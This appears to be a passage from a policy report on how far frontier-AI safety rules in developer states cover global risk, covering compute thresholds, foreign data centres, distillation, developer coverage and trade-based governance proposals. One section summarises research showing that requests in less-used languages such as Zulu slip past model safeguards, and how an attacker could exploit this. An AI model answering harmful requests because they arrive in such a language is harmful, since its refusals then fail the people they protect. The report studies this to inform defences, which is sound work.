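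Capable models below the thresholds already exist. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4-Pro was trained with 9.7 × 10^24 operations, 3% below the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used an estimated 5.8 × 10^24, yet it scores about the same as Grok 4, which used an estimated 5 × 10^26. The two were released less than seven months apart, too short a time for falling compute requirements to explain an 86-fold difference. The figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and xAI may have used its computing power inefficiently. But only Grok 4 is above California's threshold, so the state's law treats two roughly equal models differently.

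Legislators could lower the thresholds, but if efficiency triples each year, they would have to cut them by two-thirds annually to keep covering the same capability. After about four years the threshold would be 10^24 operations, and the law would cover small companies whose models pose little danger. Under SB 53, a Californian agency recommends updates to the law's definitions every year, and the European Commission can designate a model for coverage even if it falls below the EU threshold. Designation fits the problem better because officials can consider what a model does, though someone has to test the model first.

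### Data centres in India and Singapore

*Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) disputes the assumption that poorer countries can play only a marginal part in preventing an AI catastrophe. It argues that India, Singapore and some other countries could matter because companies might train dangerous models in data centres there, local engineers could fine-tune open-weight models, and local workers provide the human feedback used in training.

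Training a model doesn't require a fast connection to users, so a company can train far from its customers, wherever it finds land, electricity and tax breaks. Abungu and colleagues started from this fact in their case about data centres. They used an estimate that training the most capable models needs a data centre of at least 10 megawatts. They pointed to an Amazon data centre in South Africa with its own 10-megawatt solar farm, and to plans by Amazon and Microsoft for more than a gigawatt each in India over ten years.

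The 10-megawatt minimum is now far too low, because a typical frontier cluster draws 130 to 180 megawatts. The output of the South African solar farm would fall well short of that. A gigawatt could power five to seven such clusters, which makes India a plausible host if the companies carry out their plans and concentrate the capacity instead of spreading it over many sites for ordinary cloud customers. But all countries other than the United States and China together host only about 18% of the world's AI computing power.

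An American company that trains a model abroad is still bound by rules that apply to the company itself. SB 53 would apply to OpenAI if it trained a model in Hyderabad. Abungu and colleagues accept that American regulation is probably the main way to control the leading companies. The host country matters more when the developer comes from a state with weak rules on training. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres to use Nvidia chips that they couldn't get in China. If so, the host governments had a power over those training runs that Washington lacked.

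A country that hosts a data centre can make the operator identify its customers and report large training runs, and can send inspectors. Unlike the Philippine regulator trying to collect a fine, the host has valuable equipment on its own territory. The chips can't be moved abroad overnight, and the government can stop a training run by cutting the power. But the ability to train models at a distance also weakens each host's bargaining position, because a company that dislikes Malaysia's conditions can train its next model in Indonesia. Hosts would need common conditions for the same reason that small markets do.

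### Fine-tuning and human feedback

Fine-tuning has become a greater concern since 2023. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* describes low-rank adaptation, in which a developer leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. This works on modest hardware, so a small team can adapt an open model that it could not have trained from scratch. The paper recommends that governments require those who fine-tune the most advanced models to provide risk assessments, and to get approval before release if the assessment finds severe risk.

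However, any one country matters less because fine-tuning is cheap. A team in Bangalore that needed official approval could send its changes to a colleague in a country without such a rule, and criminals would not apply for approval anyway. The paper also cited rankings to show that India and Singapore had the skills to compete. Stanford's 2023 count included one significant model from each, but its early count of notable models for 2025 included none from either. Engineers in both countries can still modify models built elsewhere, as engineers almost anywhere now can.

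The argument about human feedback is weaker. In this form of training, people compare a model's answers and choose the better ones. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the main model to score well on those predictions. A contractor for OpenAI reportedly paid workers in Kenya about $13 to $16 a day for labelling. The paper suggests that higher minimum wages and taxes on the labelling industry would make highly capable AI more expensive to build.

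The cost would be negligible today. Doubling the pay of 10,000 workers on $16 a day would add about $40 million a year, roughly what Anthropic recently spent on computing in nine hours. Companies could also move the work elsewhere or replace some of it. In January 2025 DeepSeek described a reasoning model trained by automatically checking answers to mathematics and coding problems, without human ratings. Abungu and colleagues foresaw that other methods might replace human feedback, though they thought people would probably keep a major role.

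A tax could even make models less safe. Developers use human feedback partly to teach models to refuse harmful requests, so a company facing higher costs might cut back on that training. The paper assumes companies would not want to release a badly behaved model. Better pay and psychological support for the workers who provide this feedback are worthwhile in themselves, but they would give Kenya little influence over what OpenAI builds.

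### Companies that move

Companies often warn that strict rules will drive them away. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said that it had no plans to leave. There seems to be no public case of a frontier developer moving its headquarters to another country to escape a safety rule.

Technology companies have moved for reasons other than AI regulation. Manus, which builds AI agents on other developers' models, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025 and dismissed most of its Chinese staff. The usual explanation is that it wanted access to American investors and technology. In 2024 Elon Musk announced that SpaceX and X would move from California to Texas, and blamed a California law about gender identity in schools. These cases show that a company with mobile staff can relocate within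 months when it has enough to gain.

A frontier developer would gain little from relocating at present, since the fines under the American state laws are small. Those laws would also still apply to it if it kept American customers. SB 53 doesn't define a frontier developer by the location of its headquarters, and New York's law covers models that operate even partly in the state. A developer that left the United States altogether would need to take its model with it, and the Commerce Department could try to stop it from exporting the parameters.

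A company's threat to relocate would become more credible if a developer state adopted an expensive rule, such as one that lets the government delay releases for a year. Another government might then offer cheap electricity and lighter rules. The company would still need chips, investors and several hundred specialists willing to emigrate. A new company abroad, with a few experienced staff and rich backers, may therefore be more likely than the departure of Anthropic or Google.

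### Copying and theft

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on the first one's answers. An early example is Vicuna, a chatbot that researchers made in 2023 by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on 70,000 user conversations with ChatGPT. In a test that used GPT-4 to grade the answers, Vicuna's score was 92% of ChatGPT's.

That result overstated the copies' ability. Abungu and colleagues explain that more targeted tests showed such copies had mostly picked up ChatGPT's confident style and had much less knowledge. Orca, a later model trained on step-by-step explanations as well as answers, came closer to matching ChatGPT. Distillation therefore works better when the copier gets more varied and detailed answers, and a company can make those harder to get by limiting accounts and hiding its models' reasoning.

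Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, according to The Decoder. This is an allegation by an official of a rival government. The article suggests that distillation might explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 does so poorly on the hardest exploits, since a copy may lack abilities that the original rarely shows to ordinary users. If open developers do rely on distillation, requiring closed developers to detect mass copying could lengthen the time open models take to catch up, and a model kept inside the company would be harder to match.

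Theft of a model's parameters would eliminate the lag, because the thief would have the same model as the developer, without the filters that run on the developer's servers. Meta gave the first LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the parameters online. There seems to be no confirmed public case of theft of a leading closed model, though a foreign intelligence service that had stolen one would have good reason to keep it secret.

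### What a lead of a few months is worth

The newest capabilities still appear first at a handful of companies, so a rule on those companies applies when people know least about the danger. In the July 2026 tests, Kimi K3 trailed the best American models by a wide margin in the areas where an attacker would most want help. CAISI had also found GLM-5.2 significantly behind the strongest closed American models, although it was probably the best open model for hacking when it was released.

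Training at the frontier also needs chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. Chips still matter after a model is released, because a criminal can download it for free, but running thousands of copies at once takes hardware that few criminals own. A criminal without that hardware could still carry out one serious attack. The British institute estimated that one run of its long test cost about $85 with Claude, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

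The lag before open models catch up is most valuable as time to prepare. Anthropic's partners, for example, used Mythos to find software flaws before any open model could do similar work. Regulating frontier developers can make this possible by keeping a new model from the public while defenders use it.

How much of the lag an organisation can use to distribute repairs depends on how long it waits for access and how long the repairs take. With a six-month lag, an organisation that waits three months for access and needs two more to find and repair its flaws has one month left to get the repairs onto everybody's machines. With a four-month lag, it runs out of time before the repairs are ready. Organisations in deployer states usually wait longest for access, as the EU's cybersecurity agency did for Mythos.

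A security fix can help attackers until people install it, because the change shows where the flaw was. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before the updates reached users, at a cost of about $1,000 per release.

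## How much of the global risk the rules cover

An unregulated open-weight model can make a rule on OpenAI or Anthropic nearly useless against some dangers but hardly weaken it against others. Someone who wants help with a pathogen can go to whichever model will give it. But if a careless company loses control of an agent during training, a rule on its rivals has still prevented the accidents those rivals would have had. Counting the regulated companies is therefore only the first step in estimating how much risk the rules cover.

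### Which developers have a binding duty

The table lists Moonshot and nine companies graded in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The duty column includes only duties to manage catastrophic risks such as weapons or loss of control, so it leaves out China's content rules. The Seoul pledge, made in 2024, is voluntary.

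| Developer | Binding duty on catastrophic risk | Seoul pledge | Published safety framework | Index grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | California, EU | Signed | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI (US) | California, EU | Signed | Yes | C |
| Google DeepMind (US parent) | Probably California, EU | Signed | Yes | C |
| Meta (US) | Probably California, EU | Signed | Yes | D+ |
| xAI (US) | California, EU | Signed | Yes | F |
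| Mistral (France) | EU, for models with systemic risk | Signed | No | F |
| Z.ai (China) | None at home; EU as for Mistral | Signed | No | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | None at home; EU as for Mistral | Not signed | No | D- |
| DeepSeek (China) | None at home; EU as for Mistral | Not signed | No | F |
| Moonshot (China) | None at home; EU as for Mistral | Not signed | None known | Not graded |

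Companies disclose little about their training compute, so it is not always clear which of them have passed California's threshold. OpenAI and xAI are publicly known to have passed it, and Anthropic has written a compliance framework for the Californian law. Google and Meta have very likely passed the threshold too.

By this count, six of the ten developers have a binding duty at home. These are the five American companies and Mistral, whose duty applies to any model with systemic risk. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have no such duty and did not sign the Seoul pledge, though 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic safety pledge in December 2024. Coverage is higher when developers are weighted by the capability of their models, because the most capable models have all come from American companies.

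### Models, risks and people

Coverage by model differs greatly from coverage by developer. Stanford's researchers counted 89 notable models released in 2025 in an early tally, and only a handful of training runs are publicly known to have passed 10^26 operations. The American state laws therefore cover a small share of new models, though that share probably includes the most dangerous ones. The laws don't cover a model like Kimi K2.5, which performs about as well as a covered model but used far less compute.

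The rules cover a narrow range of risks because the American laws deal only with disasters. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a largely Chinese report, cites a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. More than 60% involved security and robustness, privacy and human rights, or transparency. The incident database draws on news reports, so part of the rise reflects more press attention. Most of these incidents probably fell far short of the laws' thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The suicides behind a growing number of lawsuits against AI companies also fall short, because each death is a separate event.

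Military use is largely outside the rules too. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, and the American state laws exclude lawful federal activity. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses and have since reversed those bans. When journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he didn't know how the military had used the model. He added that the use would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision. People in other countries bear most of this risk, and no safety law in a developer state protects them from it.

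The EU, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI developers to manage large-scale risks. About 575 million people live in these places, or 7% of the world's population. The other 93% benefit from these laws only when models reach them with the safeguards in place.

### What the Seoul signatories promised and published

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In its announcement, the British government stressed that they came from several regions, including China and the Middle East. Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the Chinese signatory. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined later, bringing the total to 20 by February 2025.

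Each company promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the document as not enacted, so no authority can enforce it.

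Seven of the nine companies in the index signed, and five of those seven have published a framework. The other two, Z.ai and Mistral, still had none in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. Anthropic and Meta told the institute that they had put most of their frameworks into practice, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind said they were still working on theirs, but outsiders can't check these answers.

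A published framework can also leave out who decides whether to release a model. The institute's reviewers found that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without executive approval. xAI had no procedure linking a breach of a risk threshold to a decision about deployment. California's law requires companies to follow their own frameworks, so officials have little to enforce when a framework has a gap like xAI's.

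Companies' pledges to pause have weakened most. Anthropic retreated from its pledge to pause unilaterally, and the reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped theirs. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. However, they would pause only if their main competitors, including Chinese companies, did so at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

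Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement. This is true of the pause pledges, but incident reporting has held up better where a law requires it. Anthropic's compliance framework describes who leads the response to an incident and how the company will meet the legal deadlines. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body, though it may have meant only its own policies, since California's reporting duty applied to it by then.

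### How reviewers grade the companies

Seven outside experts graded the nine companies for the index, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, including tests for dangerous capabilities, safety frameworks and whistleblower protection. The experts gave letter grades for each area, which the institute converted to numbers and averaged. On a scale where 4.0 is an A, Anthropic came first with 2.66 and Mistral came last with 0.33.

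The six companies with a binding duty at home average 1.54, and the three Chinese companies average 0.74. But xAI, which has such a duty, scored 0.65, below both Z.ai and Alibaba, and Mistral scored lower than all three Chinese companies. The reviewers attributed the Chinese companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own safety leadership, which suggests that the content rules have some effect.

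These grades measure what companies disclose as well as what they do. The institute relied mainly on public documents and had to assume that official statements were true. It could not assess how well companies protect their models from theft, which matters a great deal to people abroad. Two of the 37 indicators give companies credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a statement against superintelligence that it organised. Mistral told AFP that the framework doesn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection is partly fair, because a company that publishes its models can't monitor users as OpenAI can, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

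The grades are reliable enough to show that no company is close to full marks and that practice varies widely. They don't measure the chance of an accident at any of these companies, and a D does not mean twice the danger of a B.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

The economist Jack Hirshleifer explained in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) why a gap in a shared defence can matter a lot or a little. He imagined an island where each landowner builds the sea wall on their own stretch of coast. If three walls are 3, 5 and 6 metres high, a 4-metre flood gets in over the lowest one, and raising the highest to 8 metres would not keep it out. The lowest wall determines the island's protection, which Hirshleifer called a weakest-link good.

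Other shared goods depend on the sum of everybody's contributions, or only on the largest one, which he called the best shot. Scott Barrett applied similar categories to global problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007):

- **Sum.** Every tonne of greenhouse gas that a country avoids emitting helps a little, even if other countries emit as before.
- **Weakest link.** Smallpox could return to any country while it was still spreading in one. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and only then could everyone else safely stop vaccinating.
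- **Best shot.** If an asteroid were heading for Earth, one successful attempt to deflect it would protect every country.

The total risk of accidents is roughly the sum of the risks at each developer, so each company that takes more care removes its own share of the danger. Deliberate misuse is closer to a weakest-link problem, in which protection depends mainly on the least careful developer. Finding and fixing flaws in widely used software is closer to a best-shot problem, since one organisation with a good model can produce a repair for everybody.

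Governments also have different incentives in each case. Hirshleifer argued that people shirk less when protection depends on the weakest link. A landowner who builds a low section of a shared flood wall, for example, lets water onto their own land as well as everyone else's. Each landowner therefore has reason to build as high as they expect the others to. But somebody who can't afford a wall, or has little to lose from a flood, may still leave a gap. Barrett notes that rich countries helped pay for vaccination in poor ones because they could not otherwise eradicate smallpox.

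### Accidents and misuse with five developers

Suppose there are five frontier developers. Each has a 5% chance of a serious accident in a year if unregulated and a 1% chance if regulated, and their accidents are independent. With no regulation, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.95^5, or 22.6%. Regulating four of them reduces it to 8.7% (1 − 0.99^4 × 0.95), and regulating all five reduces it to 4.9%. Regulating four therefore achieves 78% of the risk reduction from regulating all five (13.9 of 17.7 percentage points).

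Suppose a terrorist group wants a model's help with an attack. The group has a 20% chance of success with an unregulated model and a 2% chance with a regulated one. All five models are equally capable, and the group can use any of them.

| Developers regulated | Chance of an accident in a year | Removable accident risk removed | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.6% | 0% | 20% |
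| 1 | 19.4% | 18% | 20% |
| 2 | 16.0% | 38% | 20% |
| 3 | 12.4% | 58% | 20% |
| 4 | 8.7% | 78% | 20% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 100% | 2% |

Regulating four of the five developers does almost nothing to stop this group, because it may spend an afternoon finding the fifth model and then have the same chance of success as before. Regulating the fifth developer as well removes the whole 18 points. For accidents, regulating the fifth developer reduces the risk only slightly more than regulating any of the others.

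The accident figures are less encouraging if the unregulated company is also the most careless. If its yearly risk is 15%, the total is 30.8% with no regulation and 18.3% with the other four regulated. Regulating those four would achieve only 48% of the reduction possible from regulating all five, if regulation could also bring the fifth company's risk down to 1%. This worry seems realistic because some developers with low grades also have no binding duty at home.

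Partial coverage also achieves less over longer periods. Over ten years, the chance of at least one accident is 92% with no regulation, 60% with four of the five developers regulated, and 40% with all five regulated. Regulating four developers therefore achieves 61% of the risk reduction that regulating all five would. Even with full coverage, the danger remains large if regulated companies can't each get their risk below 1% a year.

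The misuse figures are too pessimistic if the unregulated model is weaker than the others. If it gives the group only an 8% chance of success, regulating the four better models cuts that chance from 20% to 8%, two-thirds of the reduction that full coverage would achieve. This reduction lasts until the weaker model catches up, which has usually taken open-weight models less than a year.

Many people who misuse AI also use the model they already have instead of looking for the least guarded one. Suppose that half of would-be attackers choose the least guarded model and the other half are spread evenly over the five models. With four regulated, the second half have an average chance of success of 5.6%, and the average for all attackers is 12.8%. The rules then eliminate 40% of the removable risk. They would probably stop a larger share of impulsive crimes than of planned terrorist attacks, because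 a group that spends months on a plot has time to compare models.

### Is governance only as good as the worst governed country?

The political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, took the weakest-link view in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023, writing that global AI governance is "only as good as the worst governed country, company, or technology". *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* opens with this claim. Bremmer and Suleyman concluded that governance must be watertight everywhere, since one loophole or defector could lead to leaks, let in bad actors or start a regulatory race to the bottom.

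The claim is wrong for accidents, because regulating four of the five developers lowers the annual risk from 22.6% to 8.7%. Bremmer and Suleyman could reply that an 8.7% chance each year is still intolerable when a single accident would be catastrophic. That is a strong reason to regulate the fifth developer, but it doesn't make the reduction worthless.

For deliberate misuse, the claim is nearly right when attackers can easily get a dangerous unregulated model that is about as good as the best one. It becomes less accurate as the unregulated model falls further behind, or if using it takes hardware that few people own.

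The worst governed developer with a dangerous model matters far more for global risk than the worst governed country. A country with no AI law, no frontier developer and no large data centre adds almost nothing to the risk of an accident in training. Its criminals can misuse a model, but so can criminals in well-governed countries, and a safeguard in the model works against both. Perhaps a dozen developers have dangerous models, and regulating them is much more manageable than closing every legal gap in about 190 countries.

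The argument about a race to the bottom is stronger than the arithmetic suggests, because the table assumes that the four regulated developers stay regulated whatever the fifth one does. If a government relaxes its rules because a foreign company faces none, the risk from the companies it regulates also rises. The companies' conditional calls for a pause show how this could happen.

### Who takes part in AI governance

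The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) recorded which countries had joined seven prominent initiatives outside the UN. These included the OECD's AI principles, the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI convention, and the declarations from the summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Seven countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States) were party to all of them, and 118 were party to none.

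| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven initiatives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 of 54 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 | 0% |

The count leaves out two UN resolutions and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. A country's membership in the African Union or the EU doesn't by itself count as taking part.

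Participation has widened since then. The South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries, reports that 92 countries had signed the New Delhi Declaration by March 2026, following the first AI summit in the series to be held in the Global South. Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. These figures can't directly update the UN's count, because attending a meeting commits a government to much less than signing a declaration does.

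The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, claims that the Dialogue corrects an imbalance in which the countries most exposed to AI's consequences have had the least say in the rules. Each government now has an equal seat, but neither the Dialogue nor the New Delhi Declaration can require a developer to test or withhold a model.

A country can take part in international AI initiatives without being protected by them. The Philippines signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, so it isn't one of the 118 countries left out of all seven initiatives, but it still can't make a developer in San Francisco change a model. Most of the initiatives consist of principles and declarations, so the countries left out mainly lack a voice, rather than a legal protection that the others have. A voice still matters because governments that help define what counts as a dangerous model may notice harms that American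 and European officials would miss.

Cai and Guan (2026), of Fudan University in Shanghai, argue in *The Differentiated Global South* for measuring inclusion by whether a government can evaluate models, regulate what it buys, build datasets and get computing power, because it is easy to get developing countries to sign agreements. Africa has about 260 data centres, less than 6% of the American total. Cai and Guan warn against treating the Global South as a single group, because India and Brazil can use their markets and diplomacy to influence rules, while many small island states depend on templates from UNESCO or regional bodies.

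The international network of AI safety institutes, which tests models jointly, began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Kenya was the only African member, and none came from Latin America. China was not a founding member, so the network began without the government that has authority over most of the leading open-weight developers.

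### Safeguards in less-used languages

People who use the same model don't necessarily get the same protection. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) found that GPT-4 gave usable answers to 79% of harmful requests when an attacker could try several less-used languages, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, compared with less than 1% in English. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng and colleagues, 2023) found that people were about three times as likely to get harmful content when they asked in less-used languages as in widely used ones, even when they weren't trying to get past the safeguards.

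Developers have had three years to improve on these results, so the old percentages are weak evidence of how large the gap is in today's best models. Members of the safety institutes' network later tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu, and still found that safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm.

Frontier companies promised at the New Delhi summit to strengthen their evaluations in different languages and cultural settings. According to the South Centre, they are expected to report their progress through existing channels such as the G7's Hiroshima framework, which is voluntary. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had submitted a report to that framework by June 2026. No Chinese company had, although people in many deployer states use Chinese open-weight models because they are free to download.

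Weaker safeguards in some languages most directly harm the people who speak them. A teenager who asks about self-harm in Swahili may get an answer that the model would refuse to give in English. But someone who deliberately misuses a model can choose the language as well as the model. An attacker in Chicago can translate a request into Zulu, send it to a well-regulated American model and translate the answer back. Against such an attacker, the model's safeguards are only as good as they are in its worst-protected language, so Americans also benefit from good safeguards in Zulu.

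## Proposals to reduce the dependence on developer states

The Philippine government can't make a company in San Francisco train a safer model. Most proposals for changing this rely on withholding something that the company or its home government would badly miss, such as customers, chipmaking machines or trade. Whoever controls these has to be willing to withhold them, so the table lists whose cooperation each proposal needs and what would probably happen without it.

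| Proposal | What members could withhold | Whose cooperation it needs | If they refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common standards and joint purchasing | Sales | Several buyers, and a developer that wants their business | Buyers get whatever the developer already offers |
| Conditions on chip supplies | Chipmaking machines and memory | The Netherlands or South Korea, and in practice the United States | Washington withholds American parts or raises tariffs |
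| Certification of countries | Trade in AI and in goods made with it | Most of the large markets | Members leave one after another |
| Chips only for inspected countries | Advanced AI chips | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Countries without safety rules go on importing chips |
| An agreement between the United States and China | Each government's own restraint | Both governments | Each cites the other as a reason not to regulate |

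### Common standards and joint purchasing

Five small markets can give a developer a reason to comply if one test satisfies all of them. They should find it fairly easy to agree on what to test. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every jurisdiction they mapped deals with the same four areas in similar terms, drawing on the same few international documents. Agreeing on which models to test is harder. Of the seventeen jurisdictions that define general-purpose AI, fifteen use a written description or name the kind of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea define it by a property of the model and add a number, and their numbers differ by a factor of ten.

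States could accept each other's tests instead of rewriting their laws. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes that accredited outside firms certify AI systems and that regulators in different countries rely on the certificates. International accreditation networks already make this possible for many other products, but they would have to expand to cover AI. According to the paper, companies will want certificates because they make foreign markets easier to enter, avoid repeated tests and reduce the risk of losing a lawsuit. However, a certifier needs access to the model, and a developer that dislikes the standard can refuse it.

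Governments also buy AI systems, and the same paper suggests that large buyers announce a preference for certified ones. Smaller governments could become a large buyer by ordering together, as many countries in Latin America and the Caribbean do for vaccines through the Pan American Health Organization.

A government can enforce a condition of purchase more easily than a fine because it can withhold payment. Suppose ten governments each spend $4 million a year on the same model and withhold a tenth until the developer has supplied its test results and reported any incidents. The developer then has $4 million a year at stake, which is far too little to pay for a $50 million test but more than enough to cover sending existing test results and incident reports.

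A contract can also cover conduct unrelated to the product. Australian agencies could buy only from a company that promises to tell them within 72 hours of learning that one of its AI systems, including an unreleased one, has broken into their computers. If the company broke its promise, the government could take it to arbitration. American courts generally enforce foreign arbitration awards under a 1958 UN convention, although they won't collect a foreign regulator's fine. An award would usually cover only the government's losses or a sum fixed in the contract, so the contract should set a sum large enough to deter a breach.

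All this assumes the developer wants the business. If it refuses the clause, the governments can choose another supplier, but if they download an open-weight model instead, there may be nobody to send the notice. The US government can also stop the service regardless of the contract, as it did with Fable 5. But it might find purchasing conditions harder to attack than regulation, because in July 2025 Trump set his own conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy.

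### Chipmaking machines and memory

Some deployer states supply things that frontier developers can't do without. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor in an AI chip and feeds it data. The EU and South Korea also have safety laws for developers, and in principle they could deny these supplies to a developer that ignored those laws.

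Such a refusal would be hard to aim at one company. ASML sells machines to chipmakers such as Taiwan's TSMC. TSMC makes processors for Nvidia, which sells them to cloud companies that rent them to developers. A Dutch ban would first hurt TSMC and everyone who buys its chips, including phone makers. It would also work slowly, because the machines ASML has already delivered would keep running until they needed parts or servicing. A South Korean ban on memory sales would affect developers more directly, and Nvidia could run short within months. But Nvidia's chips go to nearly every frontier developer, so South Korea would need Nvidia's help to punish only one.

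American export law also applies to many of these goods when foreign companies make them. Under the foreign direct product rule, the Commerce Department can require a licence for items that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. In December 2024 it restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, including memory from Korean factories. The department can also control foreign products through their American parts. The light source in ASML's most advanced machines, for example, comes from a subsidiary in San Diego.

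American export law can block a sale, but it couldn't make the Dutch government let ASML ship a machine. If the Dutch government refused, the United States could withhold the light sources, and ASML would then have no new machines of this kind to sell to anyone. The Netherlands and South Korea also depend on the United States for their defence, and several countries that could restrict chip supplies belong to the American-led group Pax Silica.

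The dispute over ASML concerns sales to China. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said that export controls were a Dutch decision and that an American bill to tighten them should not pass, according to Elbalad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. His government is trying to keep control of its export policy, not to use it against American developers. Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* calls controls on ASML's machines an "appealing desperation move" that might not be in the economic interest of the Netherlands or the EU.

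Such a threat is also out of proportion to most safety duties. South Korea would be risking billions of dollars in exports to make a developer run a $50 million test, and the developer might reasonably doubt that South Korea would carry out the threat. South Korea could use this leverage more credibly to defend an existing law. If Washington threatened tariffs to make South Korea drop its AI act, Korean negotiators could point out how much American AI companies would lose in a trade war.

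### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a way to make trade depend on regulation:

1. A group of governments creates an International AI Organization and agrees on minimum safety standards.
2. The organisation checks whether each country has put the standards into law and can enforce them. It certifies countries, and each country regulates its own companies.
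3. Certified countries ban imports from uncertified ones if the goods have AI anywhere in their supply chain.
4. They can also stop exporting AI chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.

The approach comes from the regulation of aviation, shipping and finance. The Financial Action Task Force, for example, lists countries with weak controls on money laundering and judges them by results as well as by the laws they have passed.

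Trager and colleagues suggest an example standard that would require licences for models trained with more than 10^24 operations, for the companies that train them and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. These rules would apply to DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5, which fall below the American and European thresholds. Home regulators would inspect their own companies, so neither the United States nor China would have to show its companies' secrets to foreigners. A country with no regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, which would suit a state that hosts large data centres but has few AI experts.

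The plan has a weaker form, in which each member decides whether to restrict trade with violators, and a stronger form, in which the organisation certifies a country only after it has written the restrictions into its own law. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) explains that governments usually have to act together to punish a violator, and each would like to leave the cost to others. The stronger form has the advantage that the punishment is automatic unless governments act together to prevent it.

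Trager and colleagues accept that the exit of a key state could start a cascade. Suppose a government loses 12 by adopting the standards and, if it stays out, loses 20 multiplied by the members' share of the world market. It then gains from joining only if that share is above 60% (12/20). It would stay in a club with 70% of the market, but if a member with 25% leaves, the share falls to 45% and every government in the same position does better outside. The United States and China together account for a little over 40% of world output, so a club of all the other countries would fall just short of 60% in this example.

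Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, think a few major players could start a regime and use trade to bring in the rest. This is plausible if the United States is among the founders. If the founders are trying to bring in the United States, they would have to give up a great deal of trade. American companies of all kinds now use frontier models, so a strict import ban would cover much of what the country exports. Cutting off its chip supply would be no easier, because American companies design most of the chips.

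### What the Montreal Protocol did with trade

The most encouraging precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in fridges and spray cans. The treaty could take effect only after at least eleven countries, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it. This condition was a practical answer to the assurance game because a government could ratify without fear that it would have to restrict its own companies while most of their rivals carried on. The treaty took effect in January 1989.

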